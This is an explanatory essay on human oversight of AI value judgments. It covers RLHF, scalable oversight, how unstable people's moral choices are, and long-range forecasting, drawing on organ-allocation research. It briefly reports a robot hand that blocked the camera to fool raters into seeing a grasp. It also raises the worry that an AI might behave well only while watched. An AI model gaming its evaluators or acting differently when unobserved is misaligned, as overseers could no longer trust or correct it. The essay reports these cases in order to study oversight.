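# Human oversight of AI value judgments, and whether amplifying human cognition improves it

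## What it means for people to oversee an AI's value judgments

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces and correct it where it goes wrong. AI developers have people rate a system's outputs during training, to steer what it learns to produce, and again afterwards, to find out whether the training worked. An evaluator is the person who rates the outputs, or a model that stands in for that person. Many ratings concern facts, but others express a value judgment, which is a judgment about which outcome or action is better rather than about what is or will be the case. People's value judgments are often inconsistent and often rest on poor predictions. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to help evaluators, such as AI-written critiques, staged arguments between AI systems and, much more speculatively, devices connected to the brain.

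### A rule for allocating livers

Suppose a health service has too few donor livers and asks an AI system how to allocate them. The system recommends offering each liver to the patient who would gain the most survival time over the next five years. An evaluator judging this advice has to answer three questions. The first is what the AI proposed, and the evaluator can establish the ranking, its inputs and its five-year horizon by reading the recommendation. The second is what will happen if the service adopts the rule, which requires predicting which patients, and how many, will get livers or die waiting. The third is how good that result is compared with the result of another rule.

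Britain's health service has used almost exactly this rule since March 2018, though people designed it, not an AI. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score behind the rule as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe two faults in the score in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

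One was a bad forecast, in which the statistical model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. This was probably because the developers fitted the two groups using separate data. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score for about three years, until a revision in 2022.

The other fault is that the score doesn't count survival after the fifth year. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live three of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 4.5 with. The score favors the older patient, by 3.5 years to 1.5. If the transplant would give the younger patient thirty more years and the older one twelve, counting whole lifetimes would reverse the order, even though none of the five-year forecasts is wrong. The developers chose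 five years because those data were readily available, so the availability of data determined how much value the score gave to later years. A patient group had objected to this in 2015, before the scheme began.

People dispute how badly the cap hurts younger patients. The health service told Narayanan and colleagues that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and the essay accepts that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. However large the harm is, the cap differs from the cancer forecast because better data would have fixed the forecast, whereas someone who objects to the cap must first say what the score should count.

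### Prediction and value

The standard way to write the two factors down is as an expected value:

V(action) = Σ p(outcome) × value(outcome)

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An evaluator can misjudge either the probabilities or the values, and the type of error can't be identified from the verdict alone. For example, a donated liver might go to patient X, who would have a 90% chance of ten extra years, or to patient Y, who would have a 50% chance of twenty. If each year counts equally, X scores 9 and Y scores 10, so Y should get the liver. An evaluator who wrongly puts Y's chance at 40% scores Y at 8 and chooses X. An evaluator who forecasts perfectly but gives no value to years after the fifteenth scores Y at 7.5 and also chooses X. More information about survival would change the first evaluator's verdict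 but not the second's.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 call for experiments on the human side of AI training, notes that asking evaluators whether something is "better or worse" draws out factual and value-laden components together. A model trained on the answers therefore learns a mixture of the two.

The formula suits some moral views better than others. According to *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, withdrawing treatment from the sickest to save patients with a better prognosis is wrong from a human-rights perspective, whatever the outcomes. The formula can still accommodate such a view if how a result came about counts as part of the result, but then the judgment depends almost entirely on the value term and hardly at all on the probabilities.

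Disagreement can also arise from values alone. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 language models, in 19 configurations, on short cases that earlier researchers had put to people. In these cases, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly. People and models gave almost the same average rating of how responsible that patient was for the behavior, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people then gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models by default left the choice to chance. This difference didn't come from a forecasting error. An evaluator who favors a lottery would rate the same AI answer in the opposite way from one who thinks the less culpable patient deserves the kidney.

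### How a comparison becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train an AI on such verdicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established its modern form on Atari games and simulated robots. For a language model, the steps are as follows.

1. The model writes two outputs for the same request, say two proposed rules for the livers with reasons attached.
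2. An evaluator picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments evaluators could also call a tie, or declare the pair impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped it.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns every output a single number.
4. Developers adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high numbers from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

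The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of scored experience, and scoring it all by hand would take too much of people's time. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback on less than 1% of it. Their contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds for each comparison. That is fast even for judging whether a simulated robot is walking, and nobody could assess an allocation policy that quickly.

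To get from choices to numbers, the method borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(evaluator prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training infers the rewards from the evaluators' choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the evaluator's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss.

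The method doesn't distinguish between firm preferences, uncertainty and shared mistakes, as working backwards through the example shows. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is about 1, whether 73 evaluators firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, all 100 are wavering, or 73 have the same fact wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random. More data mostly averages out random errors, but not a mistake that most evaluators share, which the reward model learns as a preference.

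By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collected its known failures. In one, evaluators watched a flat image of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it. In another, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The survey classed the first kind of problem as tractable and the second as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. Both cases, however, concern facts that someone with a second camera or the source text could have checked. The usual mathematics of RLHF also assumes that an evaluator's desires fit some fixed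 reward function, which is a strong assumption about anyone's views on a value question such as who should get a liver transplant.

RLHF is no longer used alone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised up to November 2026, treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model trains on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. This leaves human raters with much less factual work. It helps little with value judgments, because no program can mark an allocation rule right or wrong, so training on these presumably still relies on human preferences and models of those preferences.

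### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough. Bowman and colleagues redefined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. AI agents raise both problems in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, observes that human supervision scales poorly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

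Most of the proposals rest on the hope that evaluating work should be easier than producing it, as Leike (2024) says in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI. If an AI assistant makes evaluation easier still, people can supervise a stronger system, and can use similar help to check the assistant. Computer bugs are a favorable example because finding one may take hours, but confirming it can take a minute once a critic points to the line.

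The liver rule is only partly easy to check. A critic could point out that the score ignores everything after year five, and the evaluator could confirm that by reading the rule. But the evaluator couldn't determine from reading alone how many people the rule will leave to die on the waiting list. Deciding whether the five-year cap is a flaw also requires a view about what a transplant is for.

These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

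### Three standards of reliability

Any claim that oversight is reliable, or that a method has improved it, requires a standard. Three are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions.

The strictest standard is agreement with ground truth, an independently known correct answer. It works well for the predictive part of a judgment, such as whether a patient will survive five years, once enough time has passed to check. Leike describes two ways of applying it. Researchers can run the experiment and see what happens, or they can pay better-informed people to supply the answers. The first fails on questions nobody would want to test by experiment, such as whether an agent harmed someone, and the second fails when no better-informed people remain. Leike's talk also assumes that a ground truth is "out there somewhere", even for questions such as which of two responses is better. Philosophers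 dispute that assumption for value judgments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open whether an objective good exists, and adds that if one does, it is not yet available as a target for training.

Majority opinion is no substitute for a correct answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) argue that choices between kidney patients often have no single objectively correct answer, and that a model should reflect the spread of defensible views. Across their 14 scenarios, 17% of human answers went against the majority.

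Stability on repetition is a less demanding test. It checks whether an evaluator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. This needs no ground truth, so it applies to values as well as to predictions, and people's moral judgments fail it fairly often. (The 17% measures disagreement between people, not how often individuals change their minds.) Passing the test proves little, though, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. When Dickerson and colleagues put the scenarios to eight language models 60 times each, the less common answer made up between 0.2% and 6% of responses, depending on the model. Yet one of these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, consistently favored the patient with fewer dependents, contrary to most people's choice. The models are old by now, but that doesn't affect the logical point.

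That leaves endorsement, meaning whether evaluators would stand by a judgment later. One version is endorsement after reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the ideal, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Experiments can only approximate this with limited information and time. The paper also says that the ideal is probably not well defined for actual people, and that they would probably still disagree even if they reached it. One careful person can therefore endorse a judgment that another rejects. In such cases, the paper suggests that an AI choose something reasonable on either view or hand the question back for more deliberation.

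The other version is endorsement after the outcome is known. The British liver scheme has been through something like this. After about seven years, a review committee proposed changes, and the patient charity PSC Support particularly welcomed two of them in its September 2025 response, *NLOS*. One was to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, and the other was to include quality of life in the measure of need. Both change what the score rewards. Hindsight is informative but slow, and people see only the results of the rule they adopted, not those of the rule they rejected. Bad luck can also look like bad judgment. Patient Y had a 50% chance and was the right choice by the arithmetic above, but half the time an evaluator looking back would see a wasted liver.

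Where no ground truth exists, evaluators can use only stability and endorsement, and they rely mostly on endorsement. Long-term predictions do have a ground truth, but it arrives long after training ends. Until then, evaluators have to rely on their record with shorter forecasts, which is mixed at best.

### Assistance and enhancement

Amplification is any method that improves a person's judgment, and it comes in two forms. One is assistance, which gives the person outside input, such as critiques, forecasts or arguments, from an AI or other people. For example, before revising the liver score, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant ran 14 simulations of how different versions of it would have allocated livers, and compared the results with what happened in the scheme's first full financial year. The simulations assisted with the predictive factor and affected the value factor only indirectly,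 through the choice of what to tabulate: deaths and removals from the list, the share of liver-cancer patients ranked first, and total life-years.

Enhancement changes how the brain itself works, for instance by improving memory or attention. People usually think of brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity for a computer and sometimes also stimulate the brain. An interface that only records brain activity to let someone type faster doesn't change how they think, so it is closer to assistance.

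Assistance and enhancement fail in different ways. An assisted evaluator depends on the assistant, which may share the faults of the AI under review. Help can also make a poor judge worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, would remove the biases of strong judges but magnify those of weak ones. An enhanced evaluator would depend less on an outside adviser, but even a sharper memory would not supply information they never had, such as how long a patient with liver cancer will live.

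## How stable human value judgments are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave people the same choices between kidney patients several times. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. RLHF treats such choices as evidence of what people want, so it matters how much of this variation is random, how much depends on the wording of the question, and how much comes from people changing their minds for good reason.

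### Repeating the same choice

In each comparison, participants saw two invented patients and chose which should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were roughly two days apart. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers reshuffled their layout each time so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. The results cover only those 404, who are probably more conscientious than the average paid rater.

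Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match that person's usual answer:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the comparison

The score is the share of times a person picked their usual patient, meaning the one they picked at least half the time, so it runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8, which Keswani and colleagues count as 20% response instability. This measure makes people look more stable than a simple retest would. If someone has a constant 80% chance of picking patient A, two of their answers will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

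People changed their answers significantly more often on harder comparisons. In the two easiest, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In one of the harder ones, patient A was obese, with no dependents and no convictions, while patient B was of normal weight, with three dependents and two past crimes, and had one drink a day. The patients were otherwise equal. Answers were also less stable among people who weighed more features, and slightly less stable among those who took longer to answer, which fits difficulty better than carelessness as an explanation for the changes.

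*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, supports the same conclusion. Participants answered questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second of two experiments, stability was about 99% on cases where nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% on controversial ones. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks explain little of the change in their answers.

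Judgments about kidneys don't seem to be unusually unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, six to eight days apart, about dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice a few people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8% to 20% of these participants switched between saying the person should and should not make the sacrifice. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to two standard morality questionnaires were about as stable as answers to such dilemmas.

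A person might waver on individual cases and still apply the same broad priorities. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured model stability, which is how far a statistical model of someone's choices in one session agrees with a model of their choices in another. They fitted a model to each person's 60 answers per session, had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected for chance:

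model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement must be estimation error, since 60 answers are few for fitting eight weights.

The researchers then split participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people stable on both, 153 unstable on both, and the rest in between. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, although that model did worse than the individual networks for every group. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with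 time since training.

These error rates don't show that the models learned the wrong values, because the researchers scored predictions against further answers from the same people, and those answers were also inconsistent. A model that had captured a person's priorities perfectly would still make a wrong prediction whenever that person's answer departed from them.

### Answers with no preference behind them

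Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should establish whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked repeatedly, months apart, about certain political issues gave close to random answers. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

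Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. They applied this scheme to 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations. In each case, one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
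| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot, which shifts with what seems salient | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
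| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | An AI's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

The percentages describe ratings that the researchers had picked out for being inconsistent, so they don't indicate how common non-attitudes are overall. They also provide little evidence about values, because 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and the like, and only four involved ethical or political content. Of those four, the researchers classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The sorting depended on their opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every greeting as a non-attitude.

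Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for finding such responses in new data: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, and compare a person's answers across items that involve the same value. All four can miss differences in interpretation. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both could pass every check, and their disagreement would look like a conflict of values even though it is partly about what the word means.

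The rewording check gave more worrying results. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that one of them judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The judgment that the prompts are equivalent is open to dispute.

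Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. But the 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flips come from simulated panels of five people. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when panels came only from the consistent half and 11 flipped when they came only from the inconsistent half, so it is unclear how much of the 18.6% is due to filtering out inconsistent people.

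The measure of inconsistency may also count careful raters as inconsistent. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across a random set of prompts. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 counts as consistent, but someone who rates a mild one at 20 and a severe one at 95 may not, even though the second person is arguably paying closer attention. The result does show that the choice of raters can change which prompts count as harmful. It is weaker evidence that filtering out inconsistent raters leaves better judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

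### When a majority helps

The usual remedy for unreliable answers is to collect more of them. Suppose five evaluators would all prefer the same kidney rule on reflection, and each gives that considered answer 80% of the time. If their lapses are independent, the chance that at least three of them give it is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, where "right" means only that it matches what the evaluators would say on reflection.

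Now suppose the lapses come from the wording, which leads all five evaluators to the other answer on one question in five. On the rest, they answer as they would on reflection. Each evaluator still gives the considered answer 80% of the time, but so does the majority, and a panel of five thousand would do no better. A majority can also do worse than a single evaluator. If a question's wording leaves each evaluator with a 40% chance of giving the considered answer, a majority of five gives it 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

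In PluriHarms, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between two phrasings of a question about reverse-engineering software, but the average changed by only 1.1 points because the shifts mostly cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters changed theirs by that much, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7.

Experiments on choices about lives have also found shared framing effects. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants gambled with lives 42% of the time when the options were described as losses and 18% of the time when they were described as gains. Most people declined the gamble under either framing, so a large enough panel would decline it under both. But by the arithmetic above, panels of five such people would vote for the gamble about 35% of the time under the loss framing and 4% under the gain framing.

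The format of a question can affect value judgments as much as its wording. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) had 500 people judge pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave a better quality of life. People gave more weight to effectiveness when they adjusted one treatment until the two seemed equally good (a matching task) than when they chose between treatments or rated them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies that the method of asking can even reverse which of two acts people consider more moral. RLHF usually relies on direct comparisons, so it would train models toward whatever that format favors.

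### The signal in unstable choices

Unstable choices can still be useful for training. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that into a reward gap of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and the model learns a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this use for constructed preferences, which vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different days. They reject it for non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them, and for variation caused by surface wording or presentation order.

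Evaluators also seem to know roughly which of their choices are firm. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare AI answers that drew on their personal details with answers that didn't. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and picked the same side 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small and concern taste more than morality. The paper used only the strong preferences to build a reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them for people outside its training data, about as often as participants repeated their own strong choices.

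Averages over many people can be very steady. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its human preference data into random halves and found a reliability between halves of 0.966 to 0.975. However, both halves came from the same questions, so a shared framing effect would appear in both without lowering the figure. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) includes a better test, in which new participants answered 30 items with slightly different instructions. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the originals. Those were judgments of probability, though, and the reactor prompts suggest that averaged value judgments can be more sensitive to wording.

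Training a reward model on many human choices appears to correct some of the annotators' lapses but leave most of them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, checked two sets of human preference data against 21 principles for AI behavior, using GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favored. In one dataset, where at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, the annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time. Two reward models trained on that data did so about 22% of the time. In the other dataset, the figures were 14.4% for people and about 13% for the models. Nobody had given the annotators these principles, so some of their deviations may have been deliberate, and GPT-4o's judgments could be wrong too.

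### Moral change or noise

Some changed answers may be improvements. A person who has worked through two hundred kidney cases may understand what they care about better than they did at the start. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes of this kind and ignore changes due to fatigue, distraction or the time of day.

Their data show how hard it is to tell these apart. The participants with the most stable responses relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out their priorities by making choices, which would favor the later answers. Other participants kept weighing many features, perhaps because their views were unformed or because they thought each case deserved separate treatment.

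Developers need to know why an evaluator's judgments changed before they can choose among the available technical fixes. Some training methods give more weight to recent choices, which suits a person whose views have developed, but if the evaluator was only tired, the AI learns from judgments affected by fatigue. Other methods treat deviations as random error. These suit a person who was distracted, but if the person has reconsidered, the AI learns a view they have given up.

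Over a week or two, most switching is probably noise rather than people changing their minds for reasons. Rehren found that such reasoning could not easily explain the switching in that study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three possible explanations for the instability in their dilemmas and found evidence for none, according to *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the work. The balance could be quite different over years, but the kidney studies were too short to show whether it is. Their participants were also laypeople judging hypothetical cases, and doctors who make such decisions for a living may be steadier.

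Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 rating project. The repeats would show which answers changed, but not why. To learn why, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. They also suggest pointing out contradictions to people who treat each case separately. An evaluator who sees both of their answers to the same case can say which one they stand by, or that they are torn.

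### Whether people are the source by definition

Some researchers who work on oversight argue for relying on people despite this instability, because people are by definition the source of information about human values. On this view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action isn't in line with human values, however sophisticated the AI's reasoning. People may still describe their values inaccurately or apply them badly, but these researchers see that as a reason to elicit judgments more carefully, for example through deliberation, incentives to reflect, and help from AI in spotting biases.

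Critics accept that information about human values has to come from humans, but they doubt the plan of making people more accurate. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on arbitrary things, such as which arguments they happened to read, so it is unclear what they would become more accurate about. Some people may also see their snap judgments as part of who they are, rather than as errors to correct. The critics would prefer that AI learn an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

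Critics also question whether people need to stay involved. They argue that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet, which would make it harder to manipulate. Defenders of human involvement ask how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting real people. They add that values change, and that an AI might behave well while people are checking it and differently once they stop.

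The defenders have the stronger argument in this last exchange, at least while people have no other way to verify what an AI has learned. But the definition makes human endorsement the standard without specifying which endorsement counts when the same person gives different answers on different days. The phrase "the best conditions for judging" is supposed to settle this, but choosing those conditions is itself partly a value judgment. The same problem affects the predicted committee. If the real committee might reverse itself next week, a mismatch between its verdict and the AI's prediction could mean that the AI is wrong about human values, or only that the committee's verdicts vary from day to day.

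## How well people foresee long-term consequences

An evaluator with stable values could still approve a harmful policy by misjudging its effects. There is little evidence about how well people predict effects ten or more years away. The most informative study is probably *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions about nuclear weapons and borders made in 1988 and 1997.

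### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = average of (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

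The score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. A person who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Without such a rule, people often shade their forecasts to avoid the mistake they dislike more, for example by overstating the risk of a war they dread. Tetlock and colleagues describe this as confusing facts with values, and it would make an evaluator's predictions hard to separate from their preferences.

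*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores are not comparable between sets of questions with different base rates. If the event being forecast happens in 10% of cases (a base rate of 10%), a forecaster can score 0.09 just by always saying 10%. If it happens in half of them, always saying 50% scores 0.25.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Going by their own descriptions of their work, four of the first group and 11 of the second were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second were experts on border disputes. Each group estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move. The researchers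 chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. They could not score the last answers until 2022.

| Topic and horizon | Cases with a change | Brier score: always forecast the base rate | Always forecast no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
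| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate benchmark uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance, so beating it takes some skill. Across all three horizons, nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. At 25 years, experts gave higher probabilities than non-experts to the cases where a new nuclear power did emerge (an average of 72% versus 52%) and lower probabilities to the others (9% versus 13%), so they weren't simply more alarmed.

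Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders. Experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, which was not a statistically significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics of a border. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Forecasters' error also grew 2.5 times faster with time on the border questions, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 on the other topic. Borders changed more often, which in itself raises Brier scores, but this doesn't seem to explain the faster growth, because the benchmark's error rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics. On the border questions, forecasters' error was a third below the benchmark's at 5 years but only about an eighth below it at 25.

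Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, the period was fairly calm, and people spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of ten percentage points, and people were told to round anything below 5% to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests treat a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate cases, although one nuclear test can settle all three.

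A single event could also have reversed a ranking. In 1997, nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

The study has another limitation as evidence about AI oversight. Participants predicted whether events would happen, but an evaluator comparing two policies has to predict what would happen under each, and someone who is good at forecasting events may not be good at this.

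### How small risks add up

Long horizons also create a problem of arithmetic. If a harm has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

because (1 − f)^T is the chance of escaping it every year. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding up the annual risks would give 100%, and carrying the annual figure over unchanged would give 1%.

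Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to check whether people's longer forecasts fitted their own 5-year ones. Someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. Forecasts rose with the horizon and were closer to the formula than to simple addition. But most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more raised their longer forecasts too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

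The judgment "too little" assumes that the risk stays constant. The researchers doubt that changing risks explain the shortfall in this period, but the outcomes don't rule it out. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years. At a constant rate, that would compound to 41% over 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%, perhaps because the most fragile borders changed first.

Misjudging how a small annual risk accumulates can reverse a value judgment. Suppose an AI recommends a policy with a certain benefit worth 5 and, each year for 25 years, a 0.4% risk of a disaster that would cost 100 and could happen only once. The cumulative risk is 1 − 0.996^25, or about 9.5%, so the expected harm is 9.5 and the policy's expected value is 5 − 9.5 = −4.5. An evaluator who weighs the benefit and the disaster correctly but takes 0.4% as the total risk expects a harm of only 0.4, values the policy at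 +4.6 and accepts it.

The policy breaks even at an annual risk of about 0.2%, so a small difference in the annual risk determines whether it is worthwhile. The scale that Tetlock and colleagues used could not have captured that difference, because even the five-year risk in this example, 2%, would have rounded to zero.

### Why long-range skill is hard to learn and to score

Experience probably won't correct the evaluator who accepted the policy. There is a 90% chance that the disaster never happens, in which case the policy looks like a success and the mistaken forecast of 0.4% gets a better Brier score than the correct 9.5%.

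The correct forecaster would score better over many such policies. But it would take about 165 independent cases, each 25 years long, for the expected gap between the forecasters' average scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. The logarithmic score would reduce that to about 80 cases. It penalizes forecasters by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so it punishes people much more for dismissing something that then occurs. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes for that reason.

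History also runs only once, so nobody can find out whether the annual risk of nuclear war after 1997 was 5% or almost nothing. In a simulated world, researchers can know the true probabilities. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on such worlds and found that all of them overestimated the probability of rare events.

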